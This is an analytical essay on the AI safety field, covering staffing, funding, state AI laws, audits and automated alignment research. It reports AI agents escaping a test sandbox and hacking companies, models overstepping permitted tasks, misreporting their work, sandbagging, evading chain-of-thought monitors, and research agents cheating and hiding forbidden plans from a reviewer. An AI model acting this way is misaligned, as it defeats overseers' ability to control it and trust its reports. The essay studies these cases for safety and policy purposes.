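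"Non-technical" work is also a broad category. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out government employees, most professors and his own staff of ten. Because some researchers also do advocacy, he then assumed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates, which changed the count to about 180 researchers and 65 advocates. He was arguing for more advocacy after major funders had rejected his group, and he kept his list of names private, so readers can't easily check how he classified people. But if the ratio is even roughly right, adding an advocate has a very different value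 from adding a governance researcher.

There is no separate headcount for strategy research, but *A genealogy of AI safety* suggests that it makes up a much smaller part of the field than it used to. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events the paper records from 2005 to 2013 to 6% from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The amount of strategy research could still have grown, since the whole field has expanded so much.

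Funding is harder than headcount to divide between technical and policy work. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. This excludes its AI policy grants but includes fieldbuilding, which can train people for either kind of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in grants that year, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which doesn't separate technical grants from policy grants. We therefore can't calculate a ratio of technical to policy funding from these figures. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers.

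More money might not immediately pay for more researchers, because only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. Some of them say they lack the time to assess promising proposals. Another competent grantmaker could therefore get several more researchers funded.

The headcounts are flawed, but they show how much the growth of policy work could change the advice to a newcomer. If technical and non-technical work both have logarithmic returns, and doubling either is worth the same, the next non-technical worker would have added three times as much as the next technical one in 2022, but only about 1.3 times as much in 2025. The 2025 figure would be about 1.6 if OpenAI had 200 technical safety researchers rather than 15. If doubling technical work were instead worth twice as much as doubling non-technical work, the next technical worker would add more under either 2025 estimate.

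### Who should do which job?

A person's particular strengths can matter more than any of these averages. Suppose A can produce 10 units of technical work or 5 of policy work in a year, while B can produce 4 or 6. If success needs both kinds of work, we might measure the value of their work as the product of the two totals. If A does only technical work and B only policy work, the value is 10 × 6, or 60. If both divide their time equally, they produce 7 units of technical work and 5.5 of policy work, for a value of 38.5. If A does only policy work and B only technical work, the value is 4 × 5, or 20.

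B should do policy even if A is better at both jobs. If A could produce 8 units of policy work instead of 5, specialising would still give 60, against 49 if both divided their time equally and 32 if they swapped jobs. The maximum would be 61.25, with A spending an eighth of her time on policy. A should still do mostly research because of comparative advantage, since she outperforms B by a larger factor there than in policy.

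In a field of hundreds, A and B hardly change the totals. With her original abilities, A is twice as productive in technical work as in policy, so under the same product rule she should choose technical work unless the field has more than twice as much of it as policy work. If headcounts are a fair guide to output, and non-technical work stands in for policy, she should have gone into policy in 2022, when technical researchers outnumbered non-technical staff three to one, and into technical work in 2025. B should have chosen policy in both years.

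Specialising has drawbacks that the example ignores. A and B may misunderstand each other, or produce work that the other can't use. But dividing their time equally would be better only if these problems wasted more than about a fifth of each total. Specialists are also hard to replace. If B leaves and A knows nothing about policy, the product is zero until B is replaced. Someone who has trained for years in one kind of work also can't quickly switch to another when the field's needs change.

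Splitting one's time is probably worse than the example suggests, because half a year of practice rarely produces half a specialist's output. Green-Lowe argues that part-time advocates have too few meetings with officials to learn which arguments work, and can't justify the cost of an office near Congress. A researcher who returns to a difficult proof or a complicated set of experiments one day a week has much the same problem. This supports having dedicated technical researchers and, equally, dedicated policy workers.

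Some people should still learn both fields. Policy employers already look for candidates who combine technical and political knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that broader teams were better at combining ideas from distant fields, but only up to about eight to ten members, after which the effect reversed. They infer that a few people with experience of both fields are more likely to produce such combinations than a large team with that experience spread across its members.

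The product model can show how much someone who improves communication adds. Take a field of 50 people like A and 50 like B, all specialised, who lose 10% of both totals to poor communication. Another specialist of either kind would raise the value of the field's work by 2%. Someone who produced nothing herself but reduced the loss from 10% to 9% would raise it by 2.2%. If A and B were the whole field, a second A would double the value of their work, while the same reduction in loss would still add only 2.2%.

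## What does each kind of work need from the other in practice?

A technology rule can fail because it limits the wrong thing. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's A800 chip complied, but according to Reuel and colleagues, it could still handle complex AI tasks and sold very well in China until officials tightened the rules a year later. Engineers could help officials draft better limits by working out how a chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips affect what it can train, which is still an open research problem.

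Reuel and colleagues list six things that people who govern AI need to be able to do: assess systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, keep them secure, turn legal goals into technical requirements, and monitor the industry. All six need technical work, but completing all of that work would not solve AI governance. Some of the tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that reports what people do with their chips could be used to spy on legitimate users.

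### Giving a legal threshold a meaning

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third American state to regulate the largest AI developers, after California and New York. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the first to require annual independent audits. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Both thresholds are fairly easy to check, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is.

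The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must have helped with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Applying this definition requires finding out whether a given model could do these things. The bill leaves that to the developer, which sets its own thresholds and explains how it assesses them, so the definition's practical force is limited by the tests that companies choose.

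Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, and Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But Reuel and colleagues found that it was unclear how to carry out such evaluations comprehensively and reliably, and that for some risks no evaluation existed. Officials with full access to a model could therefore still not know how to test it.

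Tests of behaviour can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Testers also can't try every possible input. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments, which allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different inputs only 20 fragments long.

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, considered operations that AI systems might perform a million times. To be just 55% sure that none of them causes a disaster, we must be 99.99994% sure, on average, that each one is safe. To establish that level of safety with 95% confidence, a regulator would need about five million independent tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble ordinary use, which is difficult when models can recognise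 a test.

Alignment research could improve the tests. Alignment researchers already build small models with a known flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, for their own experiments. They could run an evaluation on these models, which they call model organisms, to see whether it finds the flaw. The method is much less useful for flaws that appear only in the most capable models. Evaluators could also study a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour, but Reuel and colleagues noted that this approach was still largely untested in practice.

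### What an auditor can establish

The audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 are mainly about compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. An auditor could therefore approve a developer that followed weak safety rules it had written itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes a broader audit that includes verifying whether safety measures work. The bill fits the description of a compliance audit better, although it does require developers to explain how they use third parties to assess their safety measures. If regulators expect only a compliance audit, a firm with good accountants and a few engineers might manage, but the broader audit needs methods that researchers are still developing.

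Another provision depends more directly on alignment research, because developers can report deception only if researchers have found ways to detect it. A developer must report within 72 hours if a model deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that the incident occurred. A developer therefore won't report deception it fails to notice, and one with poor detection methods will have less to report.

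Congress could still override parts of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would stop states from creating significant new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The full text was still unpublished ten days later. If the revision passes, somebody will have to decide which laws are more protective, which is partly a technical question because a law with more duties may still cover fewer dangerous models.

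Better audit methods would be useful even if Congress overrode the Illinois law, because demand for audits and tests no longer comes only from Illinois. In November Governor JB Pritzker, who had signed the Illinois law, called on the incoming Congress to set federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* also describes the White House accord with six technology companies, a voluntary pledge that includes independent external audits.

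### Tools for slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools for automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if governments later decided to, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

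*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and the other developers learn of the danger. This scheme needs tests that competitors trust. If rivals are to pause too, each also needs a way to check that the others have done so.

Companies that rent out computing power could help with the checking, because they already collect general data on how customers use it. It is an open question whether they could tell from this data if a customer is training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, without intruding on the customer's privacy. A customer with something to hide could add misleading activity or split the work among several accounts and providers. Researchers also need to find out how efficiently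 a developer could train a large model on many small, scattered clusters of chips, so that inspectors know how small a data centre they can safely ignore.

The automated research that concerns the employees makes verification harder still. AI agents doing research use computing power to run finished models, much as a company does when it serves customers. An agreement that limited only large training runs might therefore leave much automated research unrestricted. Inspectors might have to distinguish agents improving an AI model from agents writing ordinary software.

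Participants in a slowdown can use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when to stop, even if nobody knows how to align an AI system. They also need to agree on when to speed up again. To do so safely, they need evidence that the next system will not misuse those capabilities, and this evidence would have to come from alignment research or better methods of control.

### Demonstrations and accidents

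In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent reports about AI agents a "warning shot". The agents had planned how to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The legislators warned that much digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't reliably prevent such behaviour. But they had already sponsored AI safety laws, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether such reports persuade sceptics.

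Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a leading proponent of AI acceleration. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said it might be necessary to pace AI development. An accident at his own company moved him, and a controlled experiment with the same finding might not have affected him as much. Technical staff still had to work out what the agents had done.

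### Does the method come before the demand?

Critch argued that the main way for technical research to reduce existential risk is to anticipate, legitimise and fulfil "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A researcher guesses what people will demand in 10 to 30 years and starts publishing solutions. Politicians can then see that the demand is feasible, which makes it easier to turn into law. A large company can easily claim that nobody could comply if the necessary methods are ten years away, but this is much harder if they are one year away. Once one company meets the demand, its rivals can no longer claim that it is impossible. Critch also warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

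The Illinois law follows this pattern in part. Developers had already begun to publish model cards, which describe a model and how they tested it, and Cooley notes that these can satisfy many of the law's disclosure duties. Legislators were asking for something companies had shown they could do. Audits fit the pattern less well, because Illinois required them before methods for judging a model's safety were settled. It allowed about 18 months between signing the law and the start of the audit requirement. Evidently, a legal requirement can come before the method and give people a reason to develop it.

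Critch scored research areas by how much they help to reduce existential risk, and called the scores entirely subjective. He gave interpretability and accountability 8 out of 10, agent foundations 3, and preference learning 1, although preference learning includes the feedback training that companies now use to align language models. He predicted that interpretability would be much less neglected by 2030 and that agent foundations would remain neglected. He seems to have been right about both, judging by the count of recent conference papers. Someone who accepts his argument might therefore now choose a less crowded area than interpretability.

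Christiano objected that alignment research can reduce risk without any help from governments, because giving developers more control over what their AI systems try to do makes those systems less likely to competently do things that nobody wants. He also questioned Critch's assumption that companies deploy a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Under that assumption, reliability research only makes deployment happen sooner. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed.

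The difference matters for policy. Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by one point a year. One company deploys when reliability reaches 5, and another deploys when reliability and speed add up to 10. Without extra research, both deploy after five years with a reliability of 5. If research adds two points of reliability at the start, the first company deploys after three years with a reliability of 5, as Critch would expect, and the second deploys after four years with a reliability of 6, as Christiano would expect. Now suppose a regulator sees that more reliability has become feasible and raises the legal minimum to 7. Both companies must then wait five years, which adds two points of reliability to the first company's system but only one to the second's. A rule like this therefore matters more if Critch is right about how companies behave.

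Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions about deployment. He also thought that AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe in ways that did not involve a single system with the wrong objective, though these did not necessarily make up more than half of the probability. Christiano agreed that society would face many other problems even with aligned AI, but he thought much of the remedy was to improve institutions, which computer scientists are not especially suited to do. Neither had data on how large the different risks are, although their choice of research depends mostly on this.

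Daniel Filan, who also commented on the post, complained that Critch treated demands for governance as if they were generally good. Established companies can capture a regulator, which then writes rules lenient towards them and strict towards newcomers. Filan wanted researchers to help only with demands that deserve to succeed. Audits call for the same caution, because a researcher who invents a cheap but shallow test may make it easier for legislators to require audits and for companies to pass them without becoming safer.

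### What technical researchers get from policy

Money is the simplest thing governments can provide. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with contributions from several private partners. This is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so alignment research as a whole hardly depends on it. The fund may matter more to academics, because a government grant can make an unfamiliar subject respectable within a university.

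Access to the most advanced models is harder to buy. Outside researchers often cannot study them in depth because developers want to protect trade secrets, personal data and security. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers may also lack the capacity or incentive to do all the research that society needs. The Illinois bill entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of developers' published documents. But a developer may forbid auditors to take notes or remove copies. The public will see only a summary and a redacted report, so alignment researchers will learn less from the audits than the auditors do. From 2029 a state agency must also publish anonymised information about safety incidents, which might at least show researchers which kinds of failure are common.

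Policy can also take away researchers' access to models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Researchers outside the company presumably lost access to them. Officials who want outside researchers to scrutinize dangerous models might need to exempt that work from such rules.

Rules can also get research adopted. Suppose a team finds a reliable way to detect hidden aims in a model. The Illinois bill requires developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body adopted the team's method, a developer would have to address it in its framework, and an annual audit would check whether the developer complied with what it had published. But the bill does not require anyone to turn a new finding into a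 standard, and a best practice counts only if the industry agrees on it. The team might have to spend years on committees, or find policy specialists to do so.

### How far policy has to wait for strategy

In 2017 the project manager of FHI's AI strategy programme argued that most policy work could not advance until strategists made progress. He thought no one could yet say whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents, because the answers depended on larger questions, such as how to manage an arms race. These larger questions needed what he called disentanglement, which means breaking a vague and complicated problem into parts that other researchers can study. Very few people seemed to be good at it. Because laws are hard to reverse, he advised most people interested in AI policy to build their skills and wait. The post is now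 marked as no longer endorsed.

Governments in Europe and several American states passed laws while strategists still disagreed about liability and arms races. Some of these laws may be misguided, but disclosure and incident reporting seem useful under many different strategies. Engineers need strategic advice to decide what to measure. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had made a strategic judgement that governments might need to slow automated AI research. Someone who thought the main danger was the spread of finished models would want quite different tools.

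In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe argued that any detailed plan for international control of AI, written many years in advance, would almost certainly fail. He still valued planning because it prepares people to give advice when an opportunity arises. His example was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Dafoe thought the report could not have existed without scientists as brilliant as Robert Oppenheimer, and that Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its findings, such as the expertise and credibility researchers gain. If something similar is true of technical governance research, people should start working on verification well before any government is ready to negotiate.

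### Measurement or alignment?

In these cases, policy mostly needs measurement and verification. An engineer can work out how to classify computing workloads or audit a developer's records without knowing how to give an AI system the right aims. The cases are therefore strong evidence that policy needs dedicated technical people, but weaker evidence that it needs alignment researchers. Alignment research is clearly necessary for detecting deception and deciding when it is safe to end a slowdown. It would also help check whether evaluations work.

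But measurement alone doesn't make a system safe. Suppose officials had a perfect test for misalignment and a law against deploying any model that failed it. If no developer knew how to build a model that passed, the law would amount to a ban, and officials would have to either defend it against everyone who wanted to use the technology or lower the standard. Alignment research would give them a third option by showing developers how to build a model that passes. Its importance to policy therefore depends on whether society wants to use very advanced AI at all, whereas measurement is necessary either way.

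The two fields may also compete for staff. The Illinois bill requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, and there are only several hundred such people. If 60 of the roughly 620 technical safety workers counted in 2025 became auditors, research would lose about a tenth of its workforce. This loss is partly avoidable, because many of the verification and security problems that Reuel and colleagues list suit cryptographers and hardware engineers, who need not come from alignment research.

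## Would the technical work be done without dedicated people?

A shortage of technical staff would matter much less if alignment work got done without anyone making it their main job. People commonly give two reasons to expect this. AI companies have customers who want systems that follow instructions, and AI systems are becoming able to do research.

### What customers will pay for

The commercial argument is strongest for failures that customers notice. An agent that deletes a client's files or buys the wrong thing soon loses its maker business, so companies work hard to prevent such failures. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In realistic workplace tests, Astra was much less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. It was also better at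 ignoring instructions an attacker had planted in the material it was reading. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI checks this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on an evaluation without giving itself away, it succeeded, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. But customers would have no reason to notice the change, because it mainly affects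 OpenAI's ability to detect problems.

How much a company gains from fixing a flaw depends on what the flaw costs the company itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes a certain mistake once in every thousand tasks, each mistake costs its maker a dollar in lost business, and customers run ten billion tasks a year. Fixing the mistake is worth $10 million a year to the company. Now suppose a second flaw has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. A company worth that much would have an expected loss of $1.25 billion a year, about 1% of the expected damage.

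Even a selfish company should therefore care more about the second flaw than the first, if it believes the estimate. But it can't confirm an annual risk of one in 1,000 from its sales figures. There is a 99.5% chance that nothing happens in five years, and in that time a rival that ignored the flaw could spend the money it saved on its product.

Companies also have less incentive to fix flaws that cause harm only much later. If a coding agent leaves a subtle security hole in a customer's software, an attacker may not find it for years, and by then nobody may remember which model wrote the code. Flaws that appear only in much more capable systems don't affect any customers yet. A model that would escape oversight if it could may behave exactly like one that wouldn't, as long as neither is able to, and buyers won't pay extra for a difference they can't observe. Some users even like certain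 failures, such as sycophancy, so a company that trains it away may lose a few of them.

Customers also have little influence over models that a company has not released. The security incidents of 2026 involved test versions of AI systems, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and use of models with tools. The extra monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

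That is a lot to spend on something customers never see, and it counts against the view that companies fix only problems that affect sales. But OpenAI extended the monitoring after an incident that other people knew about. If the first serious failure were irreversible, companies would not have the same chance to learn from it.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more of what it called deceptive behaviour in Astra than in the previous model. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

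Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Customers want both persistence and safety, so the market alone does not determine how much of one a company should give up for the other.

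OpenAI's decision to hold back a flagship product because of alignment tests, while it was competing fiercely with Anthropic, is probably the best evidence for the commercial argument. But business customers would soon have discovered that the model exceeded its instructions and misdescribed its work. The case shows that a company will act on failures of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that a company will act on rare or hidden ones. Jain also said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which leaves open how high it is for models that only OpenAI's staff use.

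GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. On most alignment tests it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had been selling since September, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Dishonesty about its own work had been one of the two problems with GPT-6.1. The new model may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this, since the quoted comparison is with GPT-6. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. Zvi argues that OpenAI is losing ground even where the scores are level, because a score means less when a model recognises the test.

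OpenAI did not leave any of this testing to its product teams. Its safety staff design alignment tests and can advise against a release, and they count as dedicated researchers if alignment is their main job. Commercial incentives are therefore a better argument against funding alignment researchers with donations or public money than against having them at all.

There are reasons to want some dedicated technical researchers outside the companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries. But according to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that the real targets rely on. Both findings could be right, since the tests differed, but anyone who read only OpenAI's summary would have had too favourable a picture. Unlike outside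 researchers, those inside a company also depend on it for their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and in Zvi's view, given in *AI #190*, it did not explain this well.

### Is alignment already on track?

In a forum discussion, one AI safety researcher went further and argued that it is more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment. The researcher's reasoning was that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible will probably not have been following the best safety practices of their time. Better alignment would also, in the researcher's view, speed up AI development and make misuse a more urgent problem. The researcher concluded that AI companies and their allies were giving alignment more attention than its usefulness justified.

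Steven Byrnes agreed that people who follow best practices are unlikely to be the ones who cause a catastrophe, but he still thought better practices were needed. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, yet nobody concludes that inventing high-security laboratories was a waste of time. He wanted one group to make such laboratories cheap and easy to use, another to persuade people to use them, and a third to argue against the riskiest experiments. He expected future AI to be much harder to align than current models. He thought avoiding extinction requires either never building superintelligent AI, or finding adequate methods for aligning it and getting people to follow them. This has the same structure as the model of a lasting halt, h + (1 − h)·t·g.

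Byrnes also complained that the argument mixes two claims, that alignment is easy and that institutions are in bad shape. Someone could accept the second and still want more alignment research. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the first claim because they happened at companies with some of the largest safety teams. Their best practices evidently failed to keep existing models within their limits, although nothing catastrophic happened. OpenAI described keeping increasingly capable systems aligned as a challenge the whole field will need to address.

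### Agents that work towards a score

AI systems might do the research that companies neglect, and they are already good at some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had to find a way to retrain a much smaller model so that it failed less often.

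For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the score for the other four to build on. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or using test data, and a separate monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read their code to enforce this.

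The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, a method's result was

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before),

which is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 60% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This discouraged them from fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The evaluators also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

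For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. These gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues tested the retrained models with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the models did better on almost every failure.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. At the rates given in the paper, five agents cost about $130 for that time, excluding the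 chips and the work of preparing the benchmarks, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, while there were only about four human ideas per failure. If every method were equally good and scores differed only through random error, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about 1.0. The strongest alignment researchers also may not have taken part. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can easily search through many methods than that they have better ideas.

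Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well, but the agents in both had read the same literature, so the comparison doesn't show that they could do without human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on an approach that people had already published. Removing the literature review from a sycophancy run lowered the result from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run.

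One last experiment is closer to how a company might use such agents. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, after that version had received only part of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the early version's score in Petri audits to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was working directly towards that score, and the audits covered only the ten failures, so the similar scores do not show that the two versions were equally well aligned overall.

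### Agents without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions with no benchmark to measure how well it was doing. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days for each paper, $3,000 for the use of AI models and further credit for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' work as if for the conference.

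Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the original authors' ideas. But they dropped the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the study of personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals and concluded that no useful ones existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for AI models.

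The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The experiment's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of reconsidering the project. A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions, had almost all the same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the same model did well in one study and badly in the other, most likely because only Chen's agents had a score to work with. They learned within the hour whether an idea had worked, whereas the agents in this study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

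In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) draws a distinction that fits both results. Empirical research runs experiments towards a given aim, conceptual research works out what the aim should be and how to measure it, and direct work makes a particular system more aligned. He expects empirical research to be the easiest to automate. He counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although it is often the hardest part of an empirical project. In Chen's study, people had done the benchmark design before the agents started.

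### What the companies report

AI companies report faster automation than these experiments might suggest. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but did not mention this in the 81-page system card. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That month, according to Zvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

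Outsiders can't easily check such reports. A company gains from advertising what its models can do, and one about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose risks that may never materialise. The reports also concern AI research in general, and alignment could fall behind if agents speed up all research, because a model's capabilities are usually easier to measure than its aims. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's announcement of Chen's study, presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace.

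Chen and colleagues worry that their approach may not work for harder failures. Their agents could try so many methods because each took only half an hour to train, but harder failures may show up only when an agent works for days. If each test took three days, five agents with one chip each would need three months to try 150 methods.

### Who checks the automated researcher?

In Chen's study, people had to choose a failure and find ways to measure it before agents had a goal to work towards. Agents cannot work on failures that are new, or too rare to have a benchmark, until somebody notices them. For now, human researchers would still need to identify failures and find ways to measure them, judge results that no benchmark settles, and decide how far to trust the agents.

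Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. But the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to report.

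Honest agents could still mislead people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. At every step, somebody has to estimate the probability that the new system is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

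People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an agent's mistakes may be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce so much work that reviewers may rush. Eventually, agents' arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

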